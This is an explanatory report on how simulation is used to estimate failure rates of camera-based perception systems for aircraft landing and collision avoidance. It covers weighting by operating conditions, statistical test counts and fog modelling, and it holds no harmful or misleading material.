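# Testing Perception Systems in Simulation for Rare and Dangerous Conditions, and How Far Simulated Failure Rates Hold in the Real World

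## What is being tested and why simulation is used

A perception system is the combination of sensors and software that turns raw measurements, such as camera images or radar echoes, into information about the surroundings, like where the runway is, how far away another aircraft is, or whether a pedestrian is in the lane. Aircraft, spacecraft and road vehicles increasingly depend on these systems, many of which use neural networks, programs that learn a task from large numbers of labelled examples. Before a vehicle acts on the system's output, its developers have to show how often that output is wrong. They do much of this work in simulation, where a computer generates the sensor data. They want to estimate the failure rate, which is the probability of a defined failure per stated unit of use, such as one landing approach or one mile driven. The central question of this report is how well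 a failure rate measured in simulation predicts the rate in real use.

### A camera that finds the runway

Airliners can already land automatically at suitably equipped airports, where a ground-based instrument landing system guides them down with radio beams. *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public collection of runway images, cites the high cost of installing and maintaining this equipment as one argument for using a camera instead. Airbus showed a camera-based landing aid, still at the research stage, at the VivaTech fair in 2026, according to the Spanish news report *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas* (Xataka). The aid is meant for remote airfields and for places where satellite navigation is jammed or unavailable.

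The Swiss company Daedalean built a system of this kind for small aircraft and flew it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2021. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. A forward-facing camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second. One neural network searches the images for runways, and conventional software follows the selected runway from frame to frame. A second network takes a small crop around that runway and outputs six numbers describing the runway's shape in the image. A wide runway far away looks much like a narrow one close by, so the software also needs the runway's true width, which it takes from a database, to work out the aircraft's position and orientation. A filter then smooths these estimates and computes the deviation from the intended glide path. The operating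 domain, meaning the conditions the system is designed for, covers daytime approaches to marked, hard-surfaced runways, from 2 down to 0.3 nautical miles out, with visibility of at least 4 km and the sun more than 5° above the horizon.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, take a slightly different route, and theirs shows the geometry more plainly. Their network marks the four corners of the runway in the image and attaches an uncertainty to each. The real coordinates of the corners are known. For any supposed aircraft pose $\beta$ (position and orientation), geometry gives the pixel where each corner ought to appear, and the software looks for the pose that makes the total mismatch smallest:

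$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_{k}\frac{\lVert y_k-\mathrm{proj}(\xi_k,\beta)\rVert^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

Here $y_k$ is the pixel location the network predicts for corner $k$, $\xi_k$ is the corner's true location on the ground, and $\sigma_k$ is the predicted uncertainty. Corners with higher uncertainty get less weight.

### How perception fails

Daedalean's two demonstration flights over Florida, with eighteen approaches between them, produced most of the kinds of failure that such a system can have. While cruising between airports, the prototype briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway, which is a false object, or false positive. The opposite error, a missed object or false negative, came in the evening, when FAA pilots reported that the system had not detected a runway they could see. (The final landing took place in light well below the operating domain, and the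 system never engaged.) Detection can also come late. Over a series of approaches around sunset, the distance at which the prototype first locked on to the runway shrank from about 1.4 nautical miles towards 1 as the light faded. In deliberately sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds, because its slow onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. On one approach it placed the aircraft slightly too near and too low, because of a slightly wrong runway width in the database rather than a problem with the camera.

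A wrong position estimate is most dangerous when its stated uncertainty is small. Valentin and colleagues show a case in which their network placed the far end of the runway 184 m closer than it was. They warn that a network can report high confidence in badly wrong results on images unlike those it was trained on, so its stated uncertainty is a poor safeguard for such images. They therefore use a consistency check. If one end of the runway is misplaced, no physically possible camera position fits all four corners, so the remaining mismatch is large and the software rejects the measurement. The check is weaker when the corner errors are correlated. In the extreme case, the wrong corners still fit some camera position perfectly, and the software accepts them.

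Aviation has an established vocabulary for this problem. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, define integrity as the probability that a system is either operating correctly or, once faulty, marked as unavailable. The alert limit $\ell$ is the largest error that safe operation can tolerate. Hazardous misleading information occurs when the error exceeds that limit and the consistency check still passes:

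$$P_{\text{HMI}}=P\big(|\hat x-x^*|>\ell \ \text{ and }\ \lVert r\rVert<\tau\big)$$

where $\hat x$ is the estimated position, $x^*$ the true one, $r$ the remaining mismatch and $\tau$ the threshold for rejection. Declining to answer can therefore be the correct output. On two of the Florida approaches a parallel runway came into view first and the prototype could not settle on the intended one. Its uncertainty rose and it gave no guidance.

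The severity of wrong guidance depends on who is flying and whether the error is detected. In their hazard analysis, Balduzzi and colleagues rate undetected wrong guidance as a "major" failure when a pilot is watching in clear daylight, since the pilot can look out and correct the path. In a fully autonomous landing, wrong guidance is only "minor" if a monitor detects it, because the aircraft can abandon the approach, but "catastrophic" if it goes undetected, because the aircraft may fly into the ground. A failure rate that combines detected and undetected errors is therefore of little use.

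### Why failures gather in uncommon conditions

Part of the reason is that darkness, glare and fog reduce the contrast between the runway and its surroundings, so the image holds less information. The other part is that networks do well on inputs that resemble their training examples, and there are few training examples of uncommon conditions.

The Daedalean figures show how sharply accuracy can drop on unfamiliar runways. In a snapshot taken during training, the median error in locating the near end of the runway was 1.6 pixels on held-out images of familiar runways and 17.3 pixels on runways the network had never seen. At the 95th percentile, the errors were 18 and 312 pixels. (The errors on familiar runways are somewhat understated, because some of those images were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image.) The stated uncertainties were too small on the unfamiliar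 runways, where 27% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the uncertainties had been right.

It is easier to collect images of an unfamiliar runway than of dangerous flying conditions, because anyone can go and photograph the runway. The company's recordings were also mostly of well-aligned approaches at common descent angles, and Balduzzi and colleagues say they needed more data from bad weather. When they divided the range of aircraft positions and angles into 1,000 boxes, only about 700 contained any images, and the empty ones corresponded to situations that are dangerous to fly.

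### What flight tests cannot supply

Real approaches are slow to collect. Three two-hour flights in Florida gave Daedalean just over 40 approaches of about 90 seconds each, or roughly one hour of useful images for six hours in the air. People then have to label the images by hand, which at the company's reported 20 seconds per image comes to about 1,100 hours for its 200,000 real images. A change to the software may require gathering some of the evidence again, and demonstrating a very small failure rate would take far more approaches than any flight programme could provide.

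More money would not remove the other obstacles to real-world testing. Testers cannot produce fog on demand or reproduce it exactly, so they cannot repeat an approach with only the visibility changed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, a simulator for precision approaches, add that a flight crew cannot freely introduce or systematically reproduce sensor disturbances and rare failures. Some tests would also endanger the people doing them. Nobody can responsibly stage a hundred near-collisions between crewed aircraft, or give an autopilot a false runway position close to the ground, to see how often the system copes. Risk limits experiments even with small drones. Bansal, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, chose a conservative autopilot that accepts only waypoints because commanding the motors directly in outdoor trials carries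 a high risk of a crash.

Some tests fall between simulation and flight. Airbus has a test vehicle, which Xataka describes as a sort of A350 cockpit on wheels, that carries cameras, radar and lidar around a real airport, so not every trial needs a flight. It collects real sensor data in real weather, but only from the ground.

Flight tests also make it hard to establish the ground truth, the true state of the scene, which a tester needs to score a perception system. In Florida the only reference was GPS, to which Balduzzi and colleagues assigned an uncertainty of 10 m, so a disagreement between camera and GPS could come from an error in either. A simulator provides exact ground truth. In PASS, the file that moves the virtual camera along its approach is also the record of where the camera was.

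### What a simulated test consists of

A simulated test needs a scene, a path through it and a sensor model, which is a mathematical description of what a sensor reports, including its errors and missed detections. PASS contains a typical one for a gyroscope. Reduced to a single axis, it reads

$$\Delta\tilde\theta=(1+k)\,\Delta\theta+b\,\Delta t+\varepsilon$$

The reported rotation $\Delta\tilde\theta$ over a time step $\Delta t$ is the true rotation $\Delta\theta$ stretched by a scale error $k$, plus a bias $b$ that builds up with time, plus random noise $\varepsilon$. Camera models similarly add lens distortion, darkened corners and pixel noise to images.

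In an open-loop test, developers score perception on recorded or rendered data, and the software's output does not affect what the sensors record next. PASS works this way, since the aircraft follows a prescribed path regardless of that output. In a closed-loop test, the output steers the vehicle and so changes the next sensor data. The landing study in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) is closed-loop and runs the actual pose-estimation code inside a simulation of the aircraft's motion. The difference matters for counting failures. If the software places the runway a few metres too far left, an open-loop test records one bad frame, but in a closed-loop test the aircraft also turns left, and the estimate from the next image may correct the error or make it worse. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies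 of road vehicles, cites work in which different inputs caused failures in the two kinds of test.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the result of a simulated test and the result the matching real test would give. A simulator that is milder than reality gives false confidence, and one that adds its own artefacts gives false alarms, which send engineers looking for defects that do not exist. Lambertenghi and colleagues separate a test into components, any of which may be real or simulated. The table below adapts that idea to the runway camera. The wrong runway width, the exposure limit and the 1.4-second interval come from the Florida flights, and the other examples are hypothetical.

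| Level | What the simulator has to reproduce | How a departure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Runway, markings, terrain, buildings | If the simulator draws the runway from the same database that the software consults, a wrong width in it causes no error |
| Light and atmosphere | Sun, shadow, haze, fog, rain | Glare that is too mild leaves the runway edges sharper than on a real evening approach |
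| Sensor | Exposure, lens, noise, faults | A virtual camera without the prototype's 5-millisecond exposure limit gives brighter images at dusk |
| Vehicle motion | Response to controls, wind, vibration | An aircraft that flies too steadily keeps the runway conveniently centred |
| Behaviour of others | Aircraft, ground vehicles, people, birds | Traffic that always keeps clear never blocks the view |
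| Timing of hardware | Computing delays, frame rate | A simulator that waits for each computation to finish hides the 1.4-second interval between detections |

Only some of these departures make an image look unrealistic, so a realistic image is weak evidence that simulated results will hold in the real world. Zhu and colleagues write of their own field that plausible rendering does not establish that an error model developed in simulation applies to real images. In one small example, Daedalean's training snapshot, the median error for the near end of the runway was 0.8 pixels on synthetic images. This was half the error on real images of familiar runways and about a twentieth of the error on real images of unfamiliar ones. Mistakes in the hand-made labels on real images may explain some of the gap between synthetic images and familiar runways, but a developer with only the synthetic score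 would still have overestimated the system's accuracy on real images.

### Three uses, three standards of realism

How much the gap matters depends on what the developer wants from the simulator. The least demanding use is discovering failures. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) uses falsification, an automated search for conditions that make a system violate a stated requirement. The study connected a prototype landing system to the flight simulator X-Plane, expressed the landing requirements as formal conditions on the flight path, and searched for starting positions that led to violations. Some of the failures it found seemed to come from the vision algorithm, which had stopped giving reasonable outputs. This kind of search is useful even in a crude simulator, because engineers can examine each failure and discard any that the simulator itself caused. But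 it cannot show that a system has no failures, and it will miss any whose cause the simulator doesn't model.

Comparing two versions of the software requires more from the simulator. It can be wrong about how often each version fails, but only if it is wrong by about the same factor for both. If it doubles both rates, the better version still has the lower rate. The factor differs when one version has an advantage that exists only in the simulator, for instance because its developers trained it on images from the same rendering software.

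Estimating an absolute failure rate is the most demanding use, and it is the one at issue here. Valentin and colleagues mention finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks, and note that such analysis formed an important part of the safety case for ACAS X, an airborne collision-avoidance system. An absolute rate has no second version against which the simulator's errors might cancel. It is a sum over conditions,

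$$P=\sum_{c} w_c\,p_c$$

where $w_c$ is the exposure, the share of real use that takes place in condition $c$, and $p_c$ is the probability of failure in that condition. The simulator has to get $p_c$ right wherever the product is large, and that is often in the uncommon conditions for which there are the fewest real data to check it against. Take some invented numbers. Low sun accounts for 1% of approaches, and the system fails on 1 in 100 of those and on 1 in 100,000 of the rest. The true rate is then about 11 failures in 100,000 approaches. If the simulator renders glare too gently, so that only 1 in 1,000 low-sun approaches fails, the simulated rate is about 2 in 100,000. That is more than five times too low, from a simulator that was exactly right about 99% of approaches.

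## Choosing the test conditions and defining a failure

The sum over conditions requires a list of conditions, an exposure for each, and a definition of failure. All three are choices, and each can change the resulting rate severalfold even if the perception system stays the same.

### Dividing the operating domain

Geometry is the easiest part of an operating domain to write down. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a landing approach by six ranges. (ODD stands for operational design domain, the industry's name for the operating domain.) The aircraft is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8° and within 4° of the centreline, and its yaw, pitch and roll each have limits. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers,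 changes these limits. It accepts descent paths from 1.8° to 5.2°, narrows the sideways limit to 3°, and allows 30° of roll far out but only 10° in the last 2.5 km. It also adds airports with more than one runway, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic but were left out of the first LARD collection. The task is nearly the same in both papers, but a failure rate measured on one set of approaches would not apply to the other.

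Weather is harder to specify because testers have to translate a word like "mist" into something they can measure in an image. Cappi and colleagues suggest contrast and brightness. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by limiting its domain to a single, fully visible runway in clear daylight. Bougacha and colleagues also keep to good weather, partly because some of their image sources cannot render night or bad weather. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but the conditions for a safety test should come from the intended use, and the simulator should then fit those conditions.

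A fuller division for the runway camera might look like this.

| Condition | A possible division | Where exposure figures could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Light | High sun, low sun, twilight, night | Landing times and the sun's calculated position |
| Visibility | Above 4 km, 1 to 4 km, below 1 km | Airport weather reports |
| Precipitation | None, rain, snow | Airport weather reports |
| Runway type | Lit or unlit, single or parallel, worn or fresh markings | Runway databases, weighted by number of landings |
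| Geometry | Distance, descent angle, sideways offset | Recorded flight tracks |
| Sensor state | Clean lens, wet or dirty lens, failed camera | Maintenance and fault records |
| Other traffic | None, aircraft on the runway, aircraft crossing the path | Radar and transponder tracks |

Even four levels for each of the seven conditions give 16,384 combinations. Many rarely occur because the conditions depend on one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) gives the example of landing speed, which changes with weather and visibility. Developers therefore have to merge combinations, and it is sensible to merge only those in which they expect similar failure probabilities. If a group called "daytime" includes both noon and sunset, its failure rate will depend on how many sunset approaches the tester included.

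Vehicles also meet conditions outside their operating domain, which is the set of conditions they are designed for. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, sets out a hierarchy of operating conditions. Cappi and colleagues explain that it separates the operating domain from the larger set of conditions a system may encounter, and that the developer must make sure the system switches off outside the domain. A failure rate for the operating domain assumes that the system does switch off when it leaves that domain.

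### Where exposure figures come from

The FAA's annual activity survey provides an unusually direct record of the conditions in which small aircraft fly in the United States. It estimates hours flown by day and by night, in visual conditions and in instrument conditions (weather too poor to fly by looking outside). The split below combines the FAA's tables for visual conditions, *1999 General Aviation and Air Taxi Total Hours Flown Under VMC Conditions*, and instrument conditions, *1999 General Aviation and Air Taxi Total Hours Flown Under IMC Conditions*.

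| 1999 | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Visual conditions | 24.9 million hours (80.2%) | 3.3 million hours (10.6%) |
| Instrument conditions | 2.3 million hours (7.4%) | 0.6 million hours (1.8%) |

The figures are old, but the proportions may have changed less than the totals. Night made up 11.7% of visual-condition hours in 1999 and 11.4% in the FAA's *2006 General Aviation and Air Taxi Total Hours Flown Under VMC Conditions*. The survey still runs, and Wood (2026), in *GA*, reports more than 29 million general aviation hours for 2024.

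This table shows why exposure has to be measured for combinations of conditions. In 1999, night accounted for 12.4% of all flying hours, instrument weather for 9.2%, and the two together for 1.8%. Multiplying the two separate totals gives only 1.1%, which understates the worst combination by more than a third. Exposure also varies by location. Instrument weather made up about 6% of hours for aircraft based in the FAA's Central region and 21% for those based in Alaska.

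Hours flown in instrument conditions are still a poor substitute for the number of approaches flown in them, because an aircraft in cloud at 8,000 feet is in instrument conditions even if the runway below is clear. To measure exposure per approach, a developer would have to match individual landings with the airport's weather reports at the time.

Air traffic has to be modeled because the test depends on how two aircraft move relative to each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *em overview* describes a family of encounter models built from recorded flight data, which vary with region, airspace class and altitude. A simulator can draw encounters from such a model so that each type appears roughly as often as it does in real airspace. For roads, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Quantifying the Operating Conditions of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Vehicles* presents a first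 tool of a similar kind.

Image collections usually ignore exposure. For every runway, Bougacha and colleagues take ten random poses in each of three distance bands, sampling evenly across the permitted ranges. This gives good coverage, but an average score over the collection depends on the designers' sampling plan and is a poor measure of performance in ordinary flying.

### What an average score hides

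*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a study from Airbus and the French aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, tested how a runway detector performs at night. The researchers trained a standard detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 US airports, then tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night images, all real and from the same eight airports, none of which appeared in the training data.

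Their metric is average precision. The detector draws a box around what it takes to be the runway, and the test compares this with the correct box by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The result, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A box counts as correct if the overlap passes a threshold $t$. Precision is then the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of runways it finds. Accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision, so $\mathrm{AP}_t$ averages precision over the whole range of recall. The reported score averages again over ten thresholds:

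$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t\in\{0.50,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}}\mathrm{AP}_t$$

A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a tenth of its width has an overlap of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, so it counts as correct at the seven lowest thresholds and wrong at the three highest.

The researchers also trained detectors with 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 12, half of them night scenes. On a scale of 0 to 100, the results were:

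| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Synthetic only, day and night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Real and synthetic, mixed at random | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Real and synthetic, in equal numbers at each training step | 64.73 | 42.00 |
| As above, with a term that makes the network represent both kinds alike | 67.50 | 43.75 |

If night made up 12% of use, as it did in the 1999 survey, a weighted average of the first detector's scores would be about 53. That score would look like a slightly weaker daytime detector's and hide the fact that the system is close to useless after dark. Training on synthetic night scenes, with no real night images, nearly tripled the night score, but all four detectors still scored 14 to 24 points lower at night than by day. The differences among the four night scores are too small to rank the methods on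 200 images.

These scores are also not failure rates. A score of 15 does not mean that the detector misses 85% of runways, because a roughly placed box scores lower at the strict thresholds even when it is accurate enough for the next stage of the software. Chigot and colleagues generated the labels on the real images automatically from GPS positions, and errors in those labels would lower a correct detector's score.

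### Failure in an image, an approach and an accident

A failure can be defined at three levels. In a single image, the software misses the runway or misplaces it. Over a whole approach, it gives no guidance when it should, or its guidance stays wrong for long enough to matter. The third level is an accident. The requirements Balduzzi and colleagues list for the Daedalean system use several measures: false detections per flight hour, the probability of missing a visible runway for more than a set number of seconds, and the probability that the output remains marked as valid when the guidance error exceeds a limit.

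The tolerable rate depends heavily on the level at which failure is defined. For conventional landing systems that hand control back to the pilot after a fault, the FAA's *AC 20-191* says system failures should force a late go-around on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 approaches. It allows malfunctions of low-speed steering after touchdown to take the wheels off the side of the runway no more than once in ten million landings. These limits differ by a factor of ten thousand, so a failure rate means little unless its author states which event it counts.

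One way to connect the levels is to write the accident probability per approach as a chain,

$$P(\text{accident})=P(F)\;P(U\mid F)\;P(A\mid F,U)$$

where $F$ is a guidance failure during the approach, $U$ means that neither pilot nor monitor catches it in time, and $A$ is the accident that follows. (This covers only accidents that begin with a guidance failure.) Image tests don't supply any of these terms directly. They supply errors in individual frames, which may or may not add up to $F$.

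The best public illustration of that gap comes from collision avoidance. In *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) rendered 72,000 images of other aircraft in X-Plane 11, spread evenly over six cloud types, three aircraft types and four US regions. They trained one detector on the full range of conditions and another on 6,944 images from favourable conditions around Palo Alto. After scoring both on held-out images, they put each in a closed-loop simulator, where a controller used its detections of an approaching aircraft to command a climb or descent. The simulator ran 8,640 encounters, 30 for each of 288 combinations of cloud, region, time of day and aircraft type. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Every encounter would have ended in one if neither aircraft had manoeuvred.

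| Detector and condition | Image score (0 to 1) | Share of encounters ending in a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable-conditions detector, overall | 0.764 | 16.5% |
| Full-range detector, overall | 0.866 | 14.3% |
| Full-range, clear sky | 0.856 | 15.8% |
| Full-range, stratus cloud | 0.783 | 14.2% |
| Full-range, Boeing 737 | 0.983 | 14.1% |
| Full-range, King Air | 0.852 | 13.2% |
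| Full-range, Cessna Skyhawk | 0.750 | 15.7% |

The detector with the better image score also had fewer near-collisions, and the difference of 2.2 percentage points is about four times its standard error. The relation is much looser within conditions. Stratus cloud gave the full-range detector its worst image score of any cloud type but an ordinary collision rate. The Boeing was by far the easiest aircraft to detect, but encounters with it were no safer than those with the smaller King Air. Smyers and colleagues take such mismatches as a reason to run both kinds of test. The reversals may be chance, since the differences are only about one standard error with 1,440 encounters per cloud type and 2,880 per aircraft type. The data do support the claim that large differences in image score can occur without a visible difference in outcome.

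Timing probably explains part of this. The images of small aircraft show them at an average distance of 400 m. In the simulated encounters, the two aircraft approach each other at roughly 90 to 140 metres per second, so at 400 m they are three or four seconds from their closest point, and a climb that begins then adds little separation. The image score mostly measures detection at short range, but the outcome of an encounter depends on detecting the other aircraft much earlier.

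The 14.3% is not an accident rate, because it applies only to aircraft already on a collision course, nearly head-on and in straight flight, with every combination of conditions equally common. Once the detector has spotted the other aircraft, the simulated system also gets that aircraft's position from the aircraft itself, so the figure excludes errors in estimating position from the image. To convert the figure into near-collisions per flight hour, a developer would need to know how often such encounters occur and correct for these simplifications.

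### Four conditions added up

Take a hypothetical landing system and count as a failure any approach with undetected wrong guidance. Suppose that simulation gives the following rates.

| Condition | Exposure | Failures per approach | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 0.00001 | 0.000008 | 4% |
| Clear night | 15% | 0.0002 | 0.000030 | 17% |
| Daytime fog | 4% | 0.001 | 0.000040 | 22% |
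| Night fog | 1% | 0.01 | 0.000100 | 56% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.000178 | |

The total is about 1 failure in 5,600 approaches. Night fog accounts for 56% of those failures but only 1% of approaches. If the simulated failure rate is wrong by a factor of two, the total changes by 4% when the error is in clear days and by 56% when it is in night fog. An error in exposure matters as much. If night fog is really 2% of approaches, with the extra 1% taken from clear days, the total rises to 0.000278, or about 1 in 3,600.

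The developer could also exclude fog from the operating domain. Over the remaining 95% of approaches, the rate falls to 0.00004, less than a quarter of the original, even though neither the camera nor the software has improved. The lower rate is legitimate if something reliably keeps the system from being used in fog.

Aviation regulators consider individual critical conditions as well as the total. For automatic landing systems guided by radio or satellite signals, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits where and how hard the aircraft may touch down. *CS-AWO Issue 2* requires a breach of those limits to be improbable both when variables such as wind and landing weight follow their expected distributions and when any one of them is at its most critical value while the others vary as usual. On that principle, the developers of the example system would have to justify its rate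 of 1 in 100 in night fog as well as its average. EASA also forbids applicants from scaling the probabilities down to account for the share of landings that are automatic.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system completes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

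$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300,000 approaches without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. The Florida data-collection flights made roughly 40 approaches in six hours, and at that pace 300,000 approaches would take 45,000 flight hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 approaches.

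The rule explains why flight testing can verify some requirements but not others. The FAA asks that at least 95% of automatic approaches end in a successful landing and suggests showing this in flight tests with about 100 approaches. That is plausible, since 100 approaches without a failure put the failure rate below 3%. Verifying a limit of one failure in ten million would take 30 million landings without a failure. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that showing a vehicle's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some cases hundreds of billions.

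A simulator can run 300,000 approaches, but the resulting bound applies to the failure rate in the simulator and depends on the mix of conditions. In an email discussion of the Kalra and Paddock figures, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, pointed out that a comparison with human drivers is valid only under the same range and frequency of conditions. In the four-condition example, 300,000 approaches would include about 3,000 in night fog, enough to bound the night-fog failure rate at 1 in 1,000. If the aircraft later flew where 5% of approaches were in night fog, that condition alone could contribute 5 failures in 100,000 approaches, five times the limit the developer thought they had shown. Importance sampling makes better use of the same number of runs by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then weighting the results.

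The tests also have to be independent, and consecutive images are not. At six images a second, a 90-second approach yields 540 images, so a developer who counted images could claim 300,000 tests after about 560 approaches. But an image taken a sixth of a second after another shows almost the same scene, and whatever confused the network in the first is probably still there. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the errors of their runway-geometry network persist, using the integrated autocorrelation time

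$$\tau=1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between errors $k$ images apart. Averaged over the real approaches in their training data, it came to about three seconds. By that measure the 540 images are worth about 30 independent ones. Even those 30 share a runway, a sky and a camera, so for failures that depend on such things the approach is closer to a single test.

Independence affects the predicted rate as well as the count. Daedalean's tracking software drops a runway after a set number of consecutive misses. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the chance of a drop during five minutes of tracking if the network misses one image in ten. It was 0.016 when five consecutive misses break the track and 0.00000016 when it takes ten. For simplicity they treated the misses as independent, and noted that a complete assessment would include correlations. If the misses instead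 came in three-second blocks, with one block in ten lost entirely, the network would still miss one image in ten, but the software would almost certainly drop the runway at least once in the five minutes under either setting.

The same problem recurs one level up, among images or approaches that share an airport. Chigot and colleagues say that their real images of any one airport look much alike. If their 200 test images are spread evenly over the eight airports, and the correlation between results at the same airport is, say, 0.5, the effective number of independent images is

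$$\frac{200}{1+(25-1)\times0.5}\approx15$$

A simulator can render 300,000 approaches to ten runways in every kind of light, but the sample size is still ten for failures caused by features of a runway or its surroundings, such as unusual markings or a river beside it.

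## Generating night, weather and dangerous scenes

A developer who knows which conditions to test and how many tests are required still needs sensor data. The five main ways to generate it differ in how much a person specifies and how much the computer takes from recordings.

| Method | Starting material | What the tester sets | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical sensor model | True positions of the vehicles | Size and persistence of errors, detection range | Millions of closed-loop encounters |
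| Game-engine or flight-simulator rendering | A 3D scene built by hand or from maps | Path, sun, weather, faults | Changing one condition at a time |
| Weather added to recordings | Real images or lidar scans | Type and density of weather | Open-loop tests on real scenery |
| Reconstruction from recordings | Many images of one real place | The camera's path, within limits | Closed-loop tests near a recorded route |
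| World model | Very large video collections | Starting scene, the vehicle's actions, text descriptions | Searching for failures in unfamiliar situations |

### Errors added to true positions

The method that needs the fewest resources produces no images. A program takes the true position of another aircraft, adds errors like those of a real sensor, and passes the result to the software that decides how to manoeuvre. Serres, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Detect-and-Avoid Safety and Operational Suitability Analysis using an Electro-Optical/Infrared Sensor Model*, did this for a camera or infrared sensor on a slow unmanned aircraft, using an error model that the manufacturer Safran had published.

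Such a sensor measures direction well and distance badly. In the model, the direction error has a standard deviation of 0.001 radians, which is about 5 m sideways at 2.5 nautical miles. The random part of the distance error has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3% of the distance, or about 140 m at the same range. The distance error also persists from one measurement to the next:

$$e_t=\rho\,e_{t-1}+\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;n_t,\qquad \rho=e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

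Here $n_t$ is a new random number from a standard normal distribution, $\Delta t$ is the 0.1-second time step and $\tau$ is the correlation time of 5 seconds. These values make $\rho$ about 0.98, and the correlation between errors one second apart is still 0.82. If the errors were independent, the software could average most of them away within a second.

Serres and colleagues ran a million encounters for each of 26 versions of the sensor. At roughly three minutes per encounter, that is nearly 150 years of flying in total, far more than would be practical to render as video. They compared the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the avoidance system. Quadrupling the distance error made almost no difference. Larger errors in measuring how fast the other aircraft's direction was changing made the system less effective, as did a detection range below 2 nautical miles. Results like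 these help in writing a sensor specification because they show which errors the rest of the system can tolerate.

The method's weakness is that it includes only the errors someone put into it. The baseline model detects other aircraft at 2.5 nautical miles, which Serres and colleagues consider comfortably achievable in favourable atmospheric conditions. A tester can shorten this distance to represent haze, but cannot tell from the model how much to shorten it. The model also has no term for false detections, such as a bird that the camera software mistakes for an aircraft.

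### What fog does to cameras, lidar and radar

To produce images, a simulator has to model the air between the camera and the scene. Fog is the simplest case. Its droplets scatter part of an object's light out of the line of sight, and they scatter daylight from other directions into the camera. Most fog simulators use Koschmieder's law, which adds the two effects:

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

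$I$ is the brightness the camera records, $J$ the object's brightness in clear air, $d$ its distance, $A$ the brightness of the fog itself, and $\beta$ the extinction coefficient, which sets how much light fades per metre. Visibility $V$ is the distance at which contrast falls to a small fraction of its original value. If that fraction is 5%, $V=\ln 20/\beta$, or about $3/\beta$.

On a runway in fog with a visibility of 1 km, $\beta$ is about 0.003 per metre. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the white markings are 0.8, the asphalt is 0.2 and the fog is 0.7.

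| Distance | Share of light that gets through | Markings | Asphalt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100% | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 500 m | 22% | 0.722 | 0.588 | 0.134 |
| 1,000 m | 5% | 0.705 | 0.675 | 0.030 |
| 1,500 m | 1.1% | 0.701 | 0.694 | 0.007 |

The markings dim only slightly, but the asphalt brightens until it nearly matches them. At 1,500 m they differ by less than two steps on a 256-step brightness scale, and ordinary sensor noise can hide the difference. Increasing the contrast in software also amplifies the noise.

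Fog tests define visibility differently, so anyone comparing them has to check the definitions. *FogDrive*, a synthetic driving dataset (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), uses the 5% threshold, so an extinction coefficient of 0.06 per metre means a visibility of 50 m. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) uses the 2% threshold, which gives the same fog a visibility of 65 m. Verbal labels are even less consistent. "Light" fog in FogDrive has a visibility of 165 m, which is lower than the 300 to 500 m of "heavy" fog in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026).

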